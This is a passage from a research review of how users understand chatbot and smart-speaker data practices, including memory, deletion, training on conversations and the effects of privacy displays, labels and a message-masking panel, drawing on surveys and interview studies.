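Believing that a chatbot's memory ends with the conversation can also be risky. One interviewee said that memory could exist only "in the same dialogue window", which would have been a fair description before ChatGPT had a memory feature. A user who still believes this might ask something embarrassing in a new chat on a shared account, not expecting the chatbot to mention it later. Something similar happened to one of Kaleva and colleagues' interviewees, who learned about a partner's health from the chatbot on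 their shared account. The interviewee found this funny, but other people might be upset by such a disclosure.

People can also be unsure what switching memory off would do. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), only two participants disabled memory, and neither was certain of the effect. One wondered if the chatbot would also forget earlier messages in the same conversation. In ordinary use it shouldn't, but the label "memory" could refer to those messages or to what the chatbot remembers between conversations.

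### Asking the chatbot to delete

Kaleva and colleagues interviewed 14 women and four non-binary people, all assigned female at birth. Half lived in states that ban abortion. Six had deleted chatbot conversations, for privacy or to tidy up. The interviewer asked the others how they thought they would delete one.

Participants named the settings page, customer support and deleting the whole account as ways to delete their data, and these are sensible places to start. But they also mentioned closing the browser and asking the chatbot to delete the conversation. One woman imagined typing "Delete" as a message, though she said she wouldn't be very confident that it had worked. The paper doesn't report how many people suggested asking the chatbot, and at least some were answering a hypothetical question, so they may have made up the method on the spot.

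Asking a chatbot to delete a chat doesn't delete it, because the model only writes a reply. The request becomes one more message in the conversation log, and the user still has to delete the chat in the app. Some users understandably expect the request to work, because chatbots write, translate and summarise when asked. Some participants in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* similarly asked the chatbot to protect their sensitive data. A polite reply could leave a user thinking that she had changed a setting.

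Most of Kaleva and colleagues' participants expected little from deletion, whichever method they used. Fifteen of the 18 believed that the company would probably keep copies in its own systems. In the UK survey, only 5.2% thought that the company would never permanently delete their chats. The gap is too large to be chance in a small sample, and several things may explain it. The women and non-binary people in the interviews had asked about subjects such as abortion and sexually transmitted infections, some of them in places where the answers could interest the police, so they had more reason to be suspicious. They were also thinking of real companies, while the UK participants were looking at a button in an invented app. Finally, the interviews lasted over an hour and were about data practices, which gave people time to consider what a company might do with their data out of sight.

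Neither figure measures knowledge well. Companies do keep deleted chats for a while, so "the company keeps copies" is partly true. Someone who thinks companies keep every copy forever is wrong about ordinary deleted chats, and may not bother to delete anything.

Seventeen of the 18 thought the chatbot's parent company received their conversations, for purposes that included improving its services and training models. Only four were concerned about training on their health information. Eight thought the government or police might get the data. Fourteen had deleted conversations or said they would, but only three had used any of the chatbot's privacy or security settings, which included the training opt-out.

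### How often people use chatbots, and what they expect

About half of US adults now use AI chatbots, and roughly a quarter use them every day, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Daily use was less common among participants in the privacy surveys. In the UK survey, 14.7% used a chatbot daily. About a fifth of Gumusel and colleagues' participants used one at least once a day, while 29.2% used one rarely.

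Frequent use doesn't seem to bring much confidence about privacy. Gumusel and colleagues asked people how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, with statements about chatbots and their data. The average was 2.30 for feeling well informed about how chatbots handle data before starting to use one, and 1.98 for believing that chatbots handle their data securely and responsibly. The researchers recruited through LinkedIn, X, Reddit and their own contacts, and most participants were under 35 with at least a bachelor's degree, so they probably knew more about technology than the average user.

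Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States, more than a quarter of whom used it daily. Participants rated the statement that their chats with bots like ChatGPT would stay private from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). The average was 40, which is mild disagreement, but answers varied widely, so many participants must have expected their chats to stay private. Those who disagreed may have had different threats in mind, such as a hacker, a reviewer or a court.

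Nevertheless, 47% of the 300 had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, 35% their finances and 27% their mental health. People shared this information even though 82% of respondents rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. On average, respondents considered them more sensitive than emails.

Tran and colleagues then tested which uses of the data people would accept. They drew on contextual integrity, the theory that whether a flow of information is acceptable depends on factors such as who receives it, what it is about and on what conditions it is shared. Each participant read 30 short stories in which somebody had shared their ChatGPT conversations, and rated how appropriate each use was from 0 to 100. The stories varied at random in seven ways, including the recipient, the purpose and whether the user had consented.

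Most of the differences had no detectable effect. People rated sharing with a hospital about the same as sharing with a big technology company, and training future AI models about the same as personalising adverts. Ratings were about four points lower if nobody had told the user about the data collection than if someone had asked for consent in advance, and about two points lower if personal details were not removed. But even with consent, anonymised data and personal details removed, a typical story scored only about 41.

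In every story, somebody shares the chats with another organisation, so the stories don't settle how users feel about ordinary training. OpenAI can train its own model on a chat without passing it to anyone else. Reading 30 similar stories in a row may also have made people less attentive to the details. The ratings do suggest that people who distrust one use of their chats tend to distrust the others.

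### How the wording changes the figures

In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 US adults in June 2026, 53% did not know, or weren't sure, that chatbots train on people's conversations. The article reporting this figure also promotes Duck.ai, DuckDuckGo's privacy-focused service, which gives anonymous access to several companies' models. DuckDuckGo therefore benefits if readers conclude that other chatbots are hiding something. That doesn't make the figure false, but it is a reason to look closely at the question.

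DuckDuckGo's article describes the question in two ways and doesn't give its exact wording. In one place, the 53% did not know that *most chatbots* train on conversations *by default*. In another, they did not know that *their* conversations are used for training. Someone who knows that companies can train on chats, but not that this is the default, would count as uninformed under the first description and informed under the second. The first description fits what King and colleagues found about the large US providers.

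The sample also included people who don't use chatbots and so have less reason to know. The 53% combines people who had no idea with people who were unsure, some of whom would probably have given the right answer if asked to choose.

Malki and colleagues' results make it possible to see how much the question matters. For each scenario, they asked if participants had ever thought about it before, and also if they thought it was possible. The table sets their answers beside DuckDuckGo's:

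| Question | Companies train on chats | Authorities or courts can obtain chats |
|---|---|---|
| Is this possible? (Malki and colleagues) | 99.1% yes | 93.4% yes |
| Had you thought about this before? (Malki and colleagues) | 75.8% yes | 46.4% yes |
| Did you know this? (DuckDuckGo) | 47% yes | 25% yes |

The surveys covered different countries and different kinds of people, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others. But the first two rows show how the same 211 people answered two questions about the same scenario, and the figure for access by the authorities halves between those rows.

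Malki and colleagues describe the middle row as awareness, and in one place as having "heard of" a scenario, but the questionnaire asked people if they had ever "thought about" it or something similar. By this measure, 39.8% were aware that a company's staff might read chats. Someone who had read a news report about human reviewers but never thought about it again could answer no, while someone who had wondered about it without knowing that it happens could answer yes.

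Answering "Is this possible?" requires even less of participants. In one of the ten scenarios, information used in training stays in the model after the original is deleted, and 98.1% of participants said this was possible. A few minutes earlier, 52.6% had said that deleting their chats would remove what the model had learned from them. At least half of the participants must have given both answers. They may have thought that ConvoGenie would do better than other chatbots, or that "possible" meant it could happen to somebody somewhere. They may also have first learned of the possibility from the scenario and then agreed with it.

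People learn from taking part in studies like these. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) describes students who were unsure where chatbots stored their data, for how long and for what purposes. One already understood that information is very hard to remove once a company has trained on it. Another said that companies could train on private data, and attributed this view to taking part in the study.

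## Does the smart-home gap carry over to chatbots?

Malkin and colleagues found that about half of the smart speaker owners they surveyed did not know that the company kept their recordings indefinitely. In a survey by Malki and colleagues, about half of the chatbot users expected that deleting their chats would make a model lose what it had learned from them. If these are the same mistake, designers can use years of smart-home research to predict what chatbot users will get wrong, but otherwise that research could mislead them.

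### Three meanings of "carry over"

People could carry their beliefs about smart speakers over to chatbots. If the woman with the bedroom light thinks Amazon deletes the recording of her voice once the light is off, she may assume that OpenAI will also delete the message in which she describes her rash to ChatGPT. To show this, researchers would have to ask the same people about both products and find that changing someone's belief about the speaker also changes their belief about the chatbot.

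People could also make similar errors about smart speakers and chatbots without carrying beliefs over from one to the other. Both products answer within seconds, and neither shows what the company stores or how it reuses that data, so people may guess about each in the same way. If so, people who have never used a smart speaker should make the same mistakes about chatbots, and mistakes should be rarer wherever a product makes storage easy to see.

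Users' errors about smart-home devices and chatbots might only look alike, since two surveys can produce similar percentages even when their questions cover different things. It would be evidence for this if the similarity disappeared when researchers asked the same question about both products.

### Do people reason from one product to another?

Some chatbot users reason from other products, but mostly from search engines, social media and the same company's other services. For *It's a Fair Game*, researchers interviewed 19 chatbot users in 2023 and asked them to draw how the chatbot worked. Eight pictured it as what the paper calls a "super searcher". One participant said she took the same risk by using Instagram or Facebook. Another thought GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers, was safer than ChatGPT because it was "offline". Copilot also ran on remote servers, but it may have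 felt local because it appeared inside a program on the user's own computer.

*Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (Cao, Dong and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 21 people, gives a clearer example. One participant had recently learned that ChatGPT conversations had appeared in Google's search results. She stopped signing in to ChatGPT and wondered whether the same thing would happen at other companies, with Gemini, Copilot and the AI in her bank account.

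None of these comparisons involved a smart speaker. People made them while explaining themselves to an interviewer, so some may be illustrations they thought of on the spot. Beliefs about speakers seem most likely to carry over to chatbots through the company's reputation, since Google and Amazon offer both. In the hotel-booking study by Wang and colleagues, one participant was nervous about giving Gemini her credit card details but decided it was safe because "generally, I trust Google". Trusting a company's speaker could plausibly reassure people about its chatbot in the same way.

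No published study appears to have asked the same people matching questions about a smart speaker and a chatbot, so nobody knows how often beliefs about one carry over to the other. The closest is Wang and colleagues' study, in which the same people used both Gemini and ChatGPT. About half started with Gemini, so some had probably just drawn Google's role in Gemini when they left OpenAI out of their picture of ChatGPT. People evidently don't automatically apply their picture of one product to the next, even within an hour and for the same task.

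### Lining up the answers

Without a study that asked the same people about both smart homes and chatbots, the best available comparison is between different people who answered similar questions. The table shows the closest figures for five questions.

| Question | Smart home | Chatbot | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the data leave? | All 23 of Tabassum and colleagues' interviewees said that some of it was outside the home | 17 of Kaleva and colleagues' 18 interviewees thought that the chatbot's parent company received their conversations | Roughly, but both samples are small |
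| How long does the company keep it? | 48.3% said indefinitely and 41.4% said temporarily (Malkin and colleagues) | No figure for chats that users don't delete | No |
| What does deletion do? | Four of Tabassum and colleagues' interviewees suspected that the company might keep deleted recordings | 5.2% thought the company would never delete its copy, and 52.6% expected the model to lose what it had learned (Malki and colleagues) | Barely for the stored copy, and there is no smart-home figure for the model |
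| Who listens or reads? | Owners found review by an employee unacceptable for 31.3% of recordings (Malkin and colleagues) | 39.8% had thought about staff reading chats, and 91.0% thought it possible (Malki and colleagues) | No, because one is an attitude and the other a belief |
| Do people use the controls? | 7.8% had deleted a recording (Malkin and colleagues) | 31.3% had deleted chats (Malki and colleagues) | Yes, with some caution |

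The two figures that most invite comparison are the 48.3% of speaker owners who were right about how long companies kept recordings and the 54.0% of chatbot users who were right about what opting out of training does. For a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen people, the usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The margin of error is about 9 points for the 48.3% figure (116 people) and about 7 points for the 54.0% figure (211 people). The figures differ by 5.7 points, and the margin of error on that difference is about 11 points. Even if both samples had been random, the chatbot users could have been anywhere from 17 points better informed than the speaker owners to 6 points worse informed.

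The main problem is that the smart-home and chatbot questions differ, and larger samples would not solve it. The smart-home question is what a company does with a recording if the owner does nothing, while the chatbot question is how a switch affects a model that has already been trained. Someone could know the answer to the first without knowing the answer to the second.

Comparing a different pair of questions can reverse the impression. Most of the chatbot users (76.4%) wrongly expected the company to erase a deleted chat immediately. Compared with the 48.3% for speaker owners, that makes chatbot users look much worse informed about retention, although their mistake concerns a few weeks rather than an indefinite period.

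The figures for deletion are stronger evidence, because both surveys asked whether people had ever done a specific thing. Chatbot users were more likely to have deleted their history, by 23.5 points with a margin of error of about 8. They were more likely to know that they could delete it (about half, compared with 24% of speaker owners). Those who knew were also more likely to have done it, at about 63% compared with 32%, although the second figure is based on only 28 speaker owners. The surveys covered different countries and were years apart, but those differences are unlikely to explain a fourfold gap. The smart-home figure would have been a poor forecast of how many chatbot users had deleted their history.

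### Cloud storage as a third case

If hidden storage causes the errors, people should make similar errors about other products that store data in the background. Cloud storage for files, photos and email is a good test because researchers have studied it separately from speakers and chatbots.

Many people don't know that their data leaves their phone. Privacy International's *Awareness about cloud computing and where apps store data in Great Britain* reports a November 2019 YouGov survey of a representative sample of adults in Great Britain. Of the 1,699 smartphone owners, 45.6% had never thought about where their apps' data was. When asked if any of their apps used cloud storage, 10% said no and 35% didn't know. Privacy International, which was campaigning against police tools that extract data from cloud accounts, added these two groups together, but most people in the combined group had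 no belief about whether their apps used the cloud, rather than a false one.

The gap also appears when people look at their own files. Clark, Snyder and colleagues (2015), in *I Saw Images I Didn't Even Know I Had*, gave 30 Gmail users a program that gathered every image attached to their emails. Sixteen found private pictures they hadn't realised were there and wouldn't want made public, and 11 deleted some. One cause was the Sent folder, which keeps a copy of every picture a person emails. The participants were paid volunteers with an average age of 28, so the share may differ in the wider population. *Users' Perceptions of Data Ownership, Data Storage, and Their Locus of Control*, a thesis based on 16 interviews in the Washington, DC area, found that many phone users, especially Android users, didn't know what their phones had backed up.

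Anyone can open their Sent folder, unlike a company's training data. People overlooked the pictures because they didn't open that folder in their ordinary use of email. The same is true of a smart speaker's log of recordings, which more than half of Malkin and colleagues' participants had never heard of.

Beliefs about deleting cloud files are more mixed in the earlier studies that Ramokapane, Such and Rashid (2022) review in *What Users Want From Cloud Deletion and the Information They Need*. In one, most users understood that deletion was neither instant nor permanent, and that they could recover files for some time. In another, younger participants believed deletion was instant and permanent. Many cloud services move a deleted file to a bin before removing it, which may have taught some people that deletion takes time. Most chatbots show users no such bin, which could help explain why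 76.4% of Malki and colleagues' participants expected immediate deletion.

People can also underestimate what deletion does. In earlier interviews with 26 cloud users, Ramokapane and colleagues found that some didn't realise that deleting a file from a shared folder removed it for everyone. Chatbot users who think the delete button removes their data from a trained model make the opposite mistake. The cloud storage findings therefore support the idea that people misunderstand the parts of a system they don't see, but the direction of the error depends on what each product shows them.

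Smart speakers and chatbots fit this pattern reasonably well. Many people assume that the company's copy is gone once a speaker has answered or a user has deleted a chat, because they can no longer hear the sound or see the text. People who had installed a camera, and so had to think about paying for storage, were better informed.

Chatbot users, like smart-home buyers, may judge a company by its popularity when they can't see what it does with their data. Of the 21 people whom Cao and colleagues interviewed, 14 said popularity was a main reason for choosing an AI tool, and 10 of those took it as a sign that the tool protected them better. One reasoned that if he had a problem with something as big as ChatGPT, "everybody else will have a problem, too". Smart-home buyers in 2017 trusted well-known brands in much the same way. Few of the chatbot users are likely to have learned this from owning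 a smart speaker, because people judge all sorts of purchases by popularity.

### Typing and being overheard

The most obvious difference is that people type messages to a chatbot deliberately, while a smart speaker can pick up whatever is said in the room. Participants in Malkin and colleagues' study judged more than 10% of the recordings they heard to be unintentional, such as noise, television or speech that wasn't meant for the speaker. The true share was probably higher, because the researchers had filtered out recordings that the assistant had labelled as mistakes.

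This affects what people worry about. Accidental activation and constant listening were common reasons among the 28.3% of speaker owners who had ever had a privacy concern about the device. Chatbot users more often think about what to include in a prompt. In Malki and colleagues' survey, 27.0% had removed sensitive information from one, and 93.4% were not at all willing to share their banking details. A designer who relied on smart-home research would probably spend too much effort reassuring chatbot users about the microphone.

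But nearly 90% of the speaker recordings were deliberate too, and users can choose their words without knowing how long the company will keep them. Two of Malki and colleagues' participants said that humanlike conversation could catch them off guard. As chatbots gain voice modes, uploaded files and access to other accounts, users will deliberately type a smaller share of what they send.

### Seeing the history

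Most chatbots list past conversations beside the current one, whereas a smart speaker's log of recordings is usually in an app that the owner may rarely open. This probably explains much of why people delete chats more often than recordings. People delete chats partly to tidy the list, and few people see a list of their recordings.

A visible chat history should also make it obvious that the provider keeps chats, at least until the user deletes them, though no survey seems to have checked this. The history may not help users understand anything else about their data, because it shows only their own view. It may even make people more confident in a wrong belief about deletion, because they see the chat disappear when they press the button.

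### Training that deletion can't undo

The use of conversations for training seems to be the strongest reason to treat beliefs about chatbots as a new subject. Most of the smart-home studies asked about storage, sharing and hacking, and gave little or no attention to what a model learns. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* reports an experiment in which participants were much less willing to use a chatbot that offered a training opt-out than one that let them delete a conversation. Unlike opting out of training, deletion is familiar from other products.

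However, the difference is more in the research than in the products. Amazon also trains on people's requests, and deleting a recording doesn't necessarily undo that training. One participant in Malkin and colleagues' study thought that Alexa's performance "seems to suffer when I delete basic recordings". Like many chatbot users, this owner apparently believed that deletion removes what the system has learned. The belief may have been partly correct, since some Alexa features rely on recognising a particular person's voice.

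Two participants in *It's a Fair Game* thought that ChatGPT trained a separate model for each user. One of them didn't want to share her account because other people's messages might spoil her model. People who believe this could reasonably expect that deleting their data will reset the model. A smart speaker that learns its owner's voice could encourage the belief in a personal model, and so could a chatbot's memory feature. No one has counted how many speaker owners hold this belief, so researchers can't yet say whether the error is new or whether earlier surveys didn't cover it.

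The possible harm differs. A chatbot's model could in principle repeat something a user wrote, whereas speech-to-text software gives a stranger much less opportunity to extract what somebody said. This difference should shrink as vendors build home assistants on large language models.

### One provider or several companies

A spoken command to a smart speaker can pass through several companies, while a typed message to a chatbot usually stays with one. Speaker owners often remembered only the speaker's vendor, so chatbot users might also forget the companies behind add-ons.

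When booking a hotel through ChatGPT, Wang and colleagues' participants remembered Expedia and forgot OpenAI, the reverse of the pattern in the smart-speaker interviews. Both findings make sense if people include whichever company's name they notice when they think about where their data goes. On an Echo this is Amazon, even when another company's software handles the request, and in the hotel booking it was Expedia.

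The smart-speaker error sometimes appears with chatbots too. Cao and colleagues cite research in which users assumed that OpenAI was responsible for protecting their privacy in customised versions of ChatGPT, which other developers had built but which showed ChatGPT's name more prominently. Add-ons and AI agents that act on other websites will make such cases more common, so the difference between chatbots with one provider and smart speakers that involve several companies is likely to fade.

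One participant in Cao and colleagues' study wanted to know whether Alexa+ might feed her information into another company's model for comparison without her agreement.

### Other people in the house

Smart speakers record people who didn't buy them. Of the recordings that Malkin and colleagues played to participants, 32.4% were mainly of another household member and 4.3% were of a guest. The owner can usually listen to these recordings. Some owners used them to check up on babysitters, according to *Hey, Alexa, stop listening to everything I say*, a University of Michigan article about Lau and colleagues' interviews. A quarter of Malkin and colleagues' participants said they would be uncomfortable with other household members reviewing their requests.

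A chatbot account usually belongs to one person, so this problem is smaller, though people do share accounts. Chatbots affect bystanders in another way, because users paste in what other people have written. Some participants in *It's a Fair Game* shared emails they had received, and one had uploaded research data with people's full names. Others refused, and one said that sharing other people's information was "not my decision to make."

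A visitor can see a speaker on the kitchen counter and ask about it, but someone who sends an email has no way of knowing that the recipient has given it to a chatbot. Studies of speaker owners and their guests are therefore weak evidence of what email senders believe, and surveys of chatbot users leave these senders out.

### Home assistants built on language models

Alexa+ and similar assistants are both smart speakers and chatbots, so their users' beliefs would be especially useful evidence. Three studies come close to measuring these beliefs, but none reports what users of such an assistant think about data retention or training.

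Three of the 21 people whom Cao and colleagues interviewed in 2025 named Alexa+ among the AI tools they used most, and two of those three also named ChatGPT or Gemini. The researchers didn't report results by product, and three people would have been too few for a comparison.

Albayaydh, Flechais and colleagues (2025), in *AI For Privacy in Smart Homes*, interviewed 23 people, including users, developers, designers and regulators. All had experience with ChatGPT, and the researchers let them try an Alexa device connected to it. The group was well suited to questions about both products, but the interviews were about how AI could protect privacy in the home, such as by giving real-time alerts or explaining settings. The findings are mostly hopes and worries about such tools.

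*Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models* (2025) tests an assistant that runs a small language model locally, so it sends less data to the cloud. The researchers collected 100 survey responses and interviewed users, who reported more confidence in their privacy. People can feel confident without knowing where their data is, so this result doesn't show whether users understood the system correctly.

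### A study that would settle the matter

The study would recruit people who use both a smart speaker and a chatbot, and ask them the same questions about each. The recruitment notice wouldn't mention privacy. As in Wang and colleagues' study, half the participants would start with one product and half with the other, to keep the order from distorting the comparison.

Participants would first describe in their own words what happens to a request after the reply. They would then answer matched questions about each product, with a "don't know" option and a confidence rating:

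- If you never delete this request, how long will the company keep it?
- If you delete it today, could anyone at the company read it next week?
- If the company has already trained its software on it, does deleting it undo that?
- Could an employee or contractor read or hear it?
- Have you ever deleted one, or changed a setting about them?

The researchers would score the answers against the company's published rules on that day and the participant's actual settings.

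Matched answers would show whether the gaps were the same size, but not why. If the people who were wrong about their speakers were usually also wrong about their chatbots, they might be applying a belief about one to the other, they might be reasoning the same way about both, or they might know little about technology. Separating these explanations would take an experiment.

Before answering the questions, some participants would see how many of their own requests the company currently stored. Malkin and colleagues' browser extension could already retrieve a speaker's log, which had a median of 1,850 entries per person, and a similar tool could count saved chats. The number would show participants that their requests were stored without revealing the answers about retention periods, deletion or training. Whether a participant saw the number would be randomized separately for the speaker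 and the chatbot, so some would see both numbers, some only one and some neither.

If hidden storage causes the errors, showing people the speaker's number should improve their answers about the speaker, and showing them the chatbot's number should improve their answers about the chatbot. If beliefs carry over between products, the speaker's number should also change their answers about the chatbot. If the two products' errors only look alike, the numbers might help with one product and not the other, and the same people wouldn't tend to be wrong about both. Asking about an unrelated company, such as a supermarket with a loyalty card, would show whether the numbers had made people more suspicious of companies in general.

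The sample would need to be much larger than in the existing studies. If half of the participants would normally get a question right, researchers would need about 390 people who saw the number and 390 who didn't to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point improvement. The same 780 people could serve for both products because the computer assigns the two numbers separately. Any effect of one product's number on beliefs about the other would probably be smaller, and detecting a 5-point change would take about 3,120 people, or $15,600 at the $5 that Malkin and colleagues paid each participant.

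An extension would again put off some of the most cautious people, and it would reach only those who control the speaker. The researchers could ask another adult in each household to answer the questions without seeing any numbers. They should also recruit a separate group of chatbot users who have never lived with a smart speaker. If this group made the same mistakes about chatbots, owning a speaker couldn't be the main cause, though the researchers would have to allow for differences in age and income.

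Alexa+ users would need their own group, large enough to analyse separately. They would answer the same questions about a single product that keeps voice recordings, carries information between conversations and controls the lights. Comparing them with people who own an older speaker and use a separate chatbot would show whether Alexa+ users think of it as a smart speaker or a chatbot.

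## What happens when users are shown what is done with their data?

Researchers have tried several ways of showing people where their data goes, from a live display of a household's internet traffic to a panel that stops a chatbot message before it leaves the computer. The results are hard to compare because the studies measured different things.

If the woman with the rash sees a notice in ChatGPT explaining that OpenAI may train on her chats, her understanding of what the company does may improve, and her concern may rise or fall. She may state an intention to switch training off, or her behaviour may change and she may actually do it. The notice could calm her without teaching her anything, or she could learn exactly what OpenAI does and still leave the setting alone.

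### Reports on people's own devices

*Evaluating Smart Home Device Users' Responses to their (Un)Confirmed Privacy Expectations* (Khatun, Sheikh Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies. The first used IoT Inspector, the program that reports which servers a home's devices contact. The researchers invited people on the waiting list for a new release to answer a short survey, look through the report on their devices for at least five minutes, and answer a second survey. They didn't pay participants. Of the 152 people who completed the first survey, only 35 completed the second.

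Before seeing the report, 15 of the 35 participants disagreed that their devices handled personal data in their best interests, 11 agreed and nine were neutral. Afterwards, 28 agreed that most of their expectations had been confirmed. At least eight of those 28 had disagreed beforehand, so the report probably confirmed their low opinion of their devices.

Khatun and colleagues also measured satisfaction, meaning whether people thought the benefits of the devices made up for the privacy risks. More satisfied people were more likely to intend to keep their devices and ticked fewer connections they would like to block. Ticking a box didn't block anything, so the choice to block was only a stated intention.

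The second study was an experiment with 132 adults in the United States. Each named a smart speaker, television or camera they owned and its brand, then watched a progress bar during a fake analysis of their network. Half then saw a made-up report that the device had sent 90 kilobytes to advertising companies, and the others saw one that put the amount at 1.2 megabytes, about 13 times as much. At the end, the researchers told everyone that the report was fake and offered to discard their answers, but nobody asked them to.

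The two versions made no detectable difference to people's concern about data collection or their satisfaction. Their answers before the report predicted their answers afterwards much better than the report did.

This time, satisfied people were no less willing to block connections. The best predictor of willingness to block was how much companies' collection of personal information had bothered people beforehand. Khatun and colleagues suggest several reasons why the studies differed but could not test them. People who seek out a monitoring tool may think differently from people who take paid surveys. The tool's users also saw real traffic from devices in their own homes, so they may have considered what would stop working if they blocked it, whereas the survey takers may have relied on their general attitudes.

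The questionnaires could also explain some of the difference. The first study's questionnaire had only one general question about privacy concern, on whether the internet would cause serious privacy problems, and none about data collection. The study therefore couldn't have found the predictor that mattered most in the second. Neither study had a comparison group that saw no report, so neither can establish whether seeing a report makes people want to block more.

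### Six weeks with a display at home

Seymour, Kraemer and colleagues (2020), in *Informing the Design of Privacy-Empowering Tools for the Connected Home*, installed a device called Aretha in three households for six weeks. Aretha routed each home's Wi-Fi traffic and listed the companies receiving it on an always-on screen. After two weeks, it added short lessons on internet privacy. For the last two weeks, it also had a firewall that let people block traffic between a device and a company chosen from menus.

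The three homes sent data to 428 destinations. Participants became much more aware of this, and went from asking who was receiving the data to asking what their devices were sending and why. They worried more about unfamiliar names than about the companies that received the most data. On average, three destinations received 74% of a household's traffic, but only one participant mentioned how much went to Google and Facebook.

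They hardly used the firewall. There were too many companies to judge one by one, and the screen didn't show which ones were safe to block. When a father of five blocked one company, the comments on YouTube videos disappeared. He was reluctant to try again, partly because he might not have time to fix whatever broke.

Two participants responded in other ways. One man looked up the companies on the screen and decided to stop buying from some of them. A mother began to pay attention to the cookie notices and phone permission requests she had been ignoring, and the family had their daughter stop sharing accounts. The mother felt more in control by the end, but the father of five didn't. The researchers learned about these changes from interviews and could directly observe only the behaviour that passed through Aretha.

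The study covered only three households, each paid £200 in vouchers, so it can't show how common such reactions are. The man who changed his shopping habits had listed only a laptop, phone, tablet and watch among his connected devices, so his case is weak evidence about speakers and lamps.

### Explaining how an assistant works

Many people will never install a traffic monitor, but a vendor could still explain to them what its product does. Seymour and Such (2023), in *Ignorance is Bliss?*, tested explanations on UK owners of voice assistants and analysed 1,290 of the 1,314 responses they received. Each participant read about an invented assistant that worked offline, connected only to its vendor, or also used other companies' skills. Everyone read a basic description of how it worked, either alone or with any combination of information about privacy, security and what the researchers called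 trust, which made 24 versions.

The trust information was mostly about reliability, such as the chance that the assistant might mishear people or record them by accident. According to the privacy information for the version with outside skills, the provider stored recordings on its servers and used them to improve speech recognition. Participants then rated their concerns on seven-point scales.

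People who had read the privacy information were about 0.8 points less worried about whether the assistant would work properly than people who had read the trust information. They also rated a privacy breach about 0.7 points less likely. Seymour and Such conclude that privacy explanations eased privacy concerns while trust explanations made trust concerns worse.

The second half of that conclusion is unsurprising, since the trust information was a list of faults. The first half is less certain, because the researchers found no significant difference between people who read the privacy information and those who read only the basic description. Some of the apparent easing may reflect the alarm that the other explanations caused. If the easing was real, Seymour and Such suggest that the practices may have been milder than people expected, or people may have taken any mention of privacy as a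 sign that somebody had thought about it.

To test understanding, the researchers asked participants to explain the assistant in their own words, and analysed 400 of the answers. Nearly everyone got at least one point right and few made mistakes, though participants could go back and reread the description. About a sixth of them had read that a dishonest skill might use the same name as a genuine one, but none of the analysed answers mentioned this.

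Understanding a protection doesn't necessarily make people feel safer, either. *You do understand that people don't trust technology?* (2026) tested explanations of trusted execution environments, sealed-off areas of a processor that protect data while a computer works on it. The researchers measured comprehension with true-or-false questions and asked separately how safe people felt. In one comparison, 57.8% of people who got no explanation felt safe about the purpose of the data collection. The share was higher among those who got one, but they felt slightly less safe about other aspects, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

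### Labels on the box

A privacy and security label can inform people before they buy a smart device. For *Ask the Experts* (2020), researchers asked 22 privacy and security specialists what such a label should include, interviewed 15 device owners, and designed a prototype. For *Which Privacy and Security Attributes Most Impact Consumers' Risk Perception* (2021), Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues had 1,371 people judge individual entries from the label. Participants generally recognised the riskier entries as riskier, but their willingness to buy the device didn't always reflect this.

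*Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* (2023), by the same four researchers, studied 180 people and found that they were willing to pay more for devices with better security and privacy. The study used an incentive-compatible design, in which participants' choices have real consequences for them. This gave them a reason to answer truthfully, which a hypothetical question about what they would pay does not.

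*IoT Market Dynamics* (Vetrivel, Bouwmeester and colleagues, 2024) uses actual sales to suggest that affordable devices sell better when they offer good security and privacy and shoppers can see this at the point of purchase. The researchers couldn't determine the cause, and companies that give shoppers this information may also make better products in other ways.

These studies suggest that some people act on privacy information when they are comparing products. Khatun and colleagues' participants and the Aretha households already owned their devices, so acting on what they learned could mean losing something they used every day. Labels also work only if companies use them honestly. Duke Today's *Smart Devices* (2023) reports that Emami-Naeini recommends making labels mandatory, because companies with poor practices could otherwise leave them off.

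### Stopping the message before it goes

The chatbot experiment closest to everyday use had only ten participants, all computer science students at a US university. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* reports what they did, and *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* reports what they learned. The students used a copy of ChatGPT for tasks such as summarising emails and searching a car lease. The researchers had planted personal details in the documents and didn't tell the students that the study was about privacy.

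In the second of two sessions, a panel opened when a student tried to send a message containing a name, email address, phone number, physical address, date of birth or social security number. The student could replace the detail with a label such as "[SSN]", swap it for a fake one, or in some cases make it less exact, for example by keeping only the year of birth. The panel also linked to the training and memory settings and included a privacy FAQ. Students could ignore the panel and send the message unchanged.

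In the first session, without the panel, eight of the ten students showed no sign of trying to protect the information, and none masked details or opened the privacy settings. In a survey at least a week earlier, all ten had said that leaving out sensitive information was one way to protect it, so they knew what to do but were concentrating on the task.

With the panel, three students masked everything it flagged and five masked some of it. Four also began deleting details by hand before sending. Five changed a setting. Three of them only opted out of training, one only switched off memory, and one did both.

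Every student used the plain version first, so practice may have contributed to the improvement. But eight students masked details in the second hour, compared with none before, which seems like a large change to come from practice alone. The panel also made masking much easier. One student said he wouldn't normally bother, but clicking a button was simple.

At least a week after the second session, the students answered the earlier survey again. Ten suggested masking details, up from three. Only one mentioned opting out of training, compared with two before the study, but the survey questions were open-ended, so a student could know about the setting without mentioning it. Views on why privacy mattered had changed little. Only two students had opened the questions and answers, and one of them read only parts. The students remembered what they had practised but learned little from the panel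 about what a provider does with a chat.

The simulation may even have misled users. With memory switched off, the simulated chatbot used only the latest message, but the real ChatGPT can still use earlier messages in the same conversation.

### Controls that people misread

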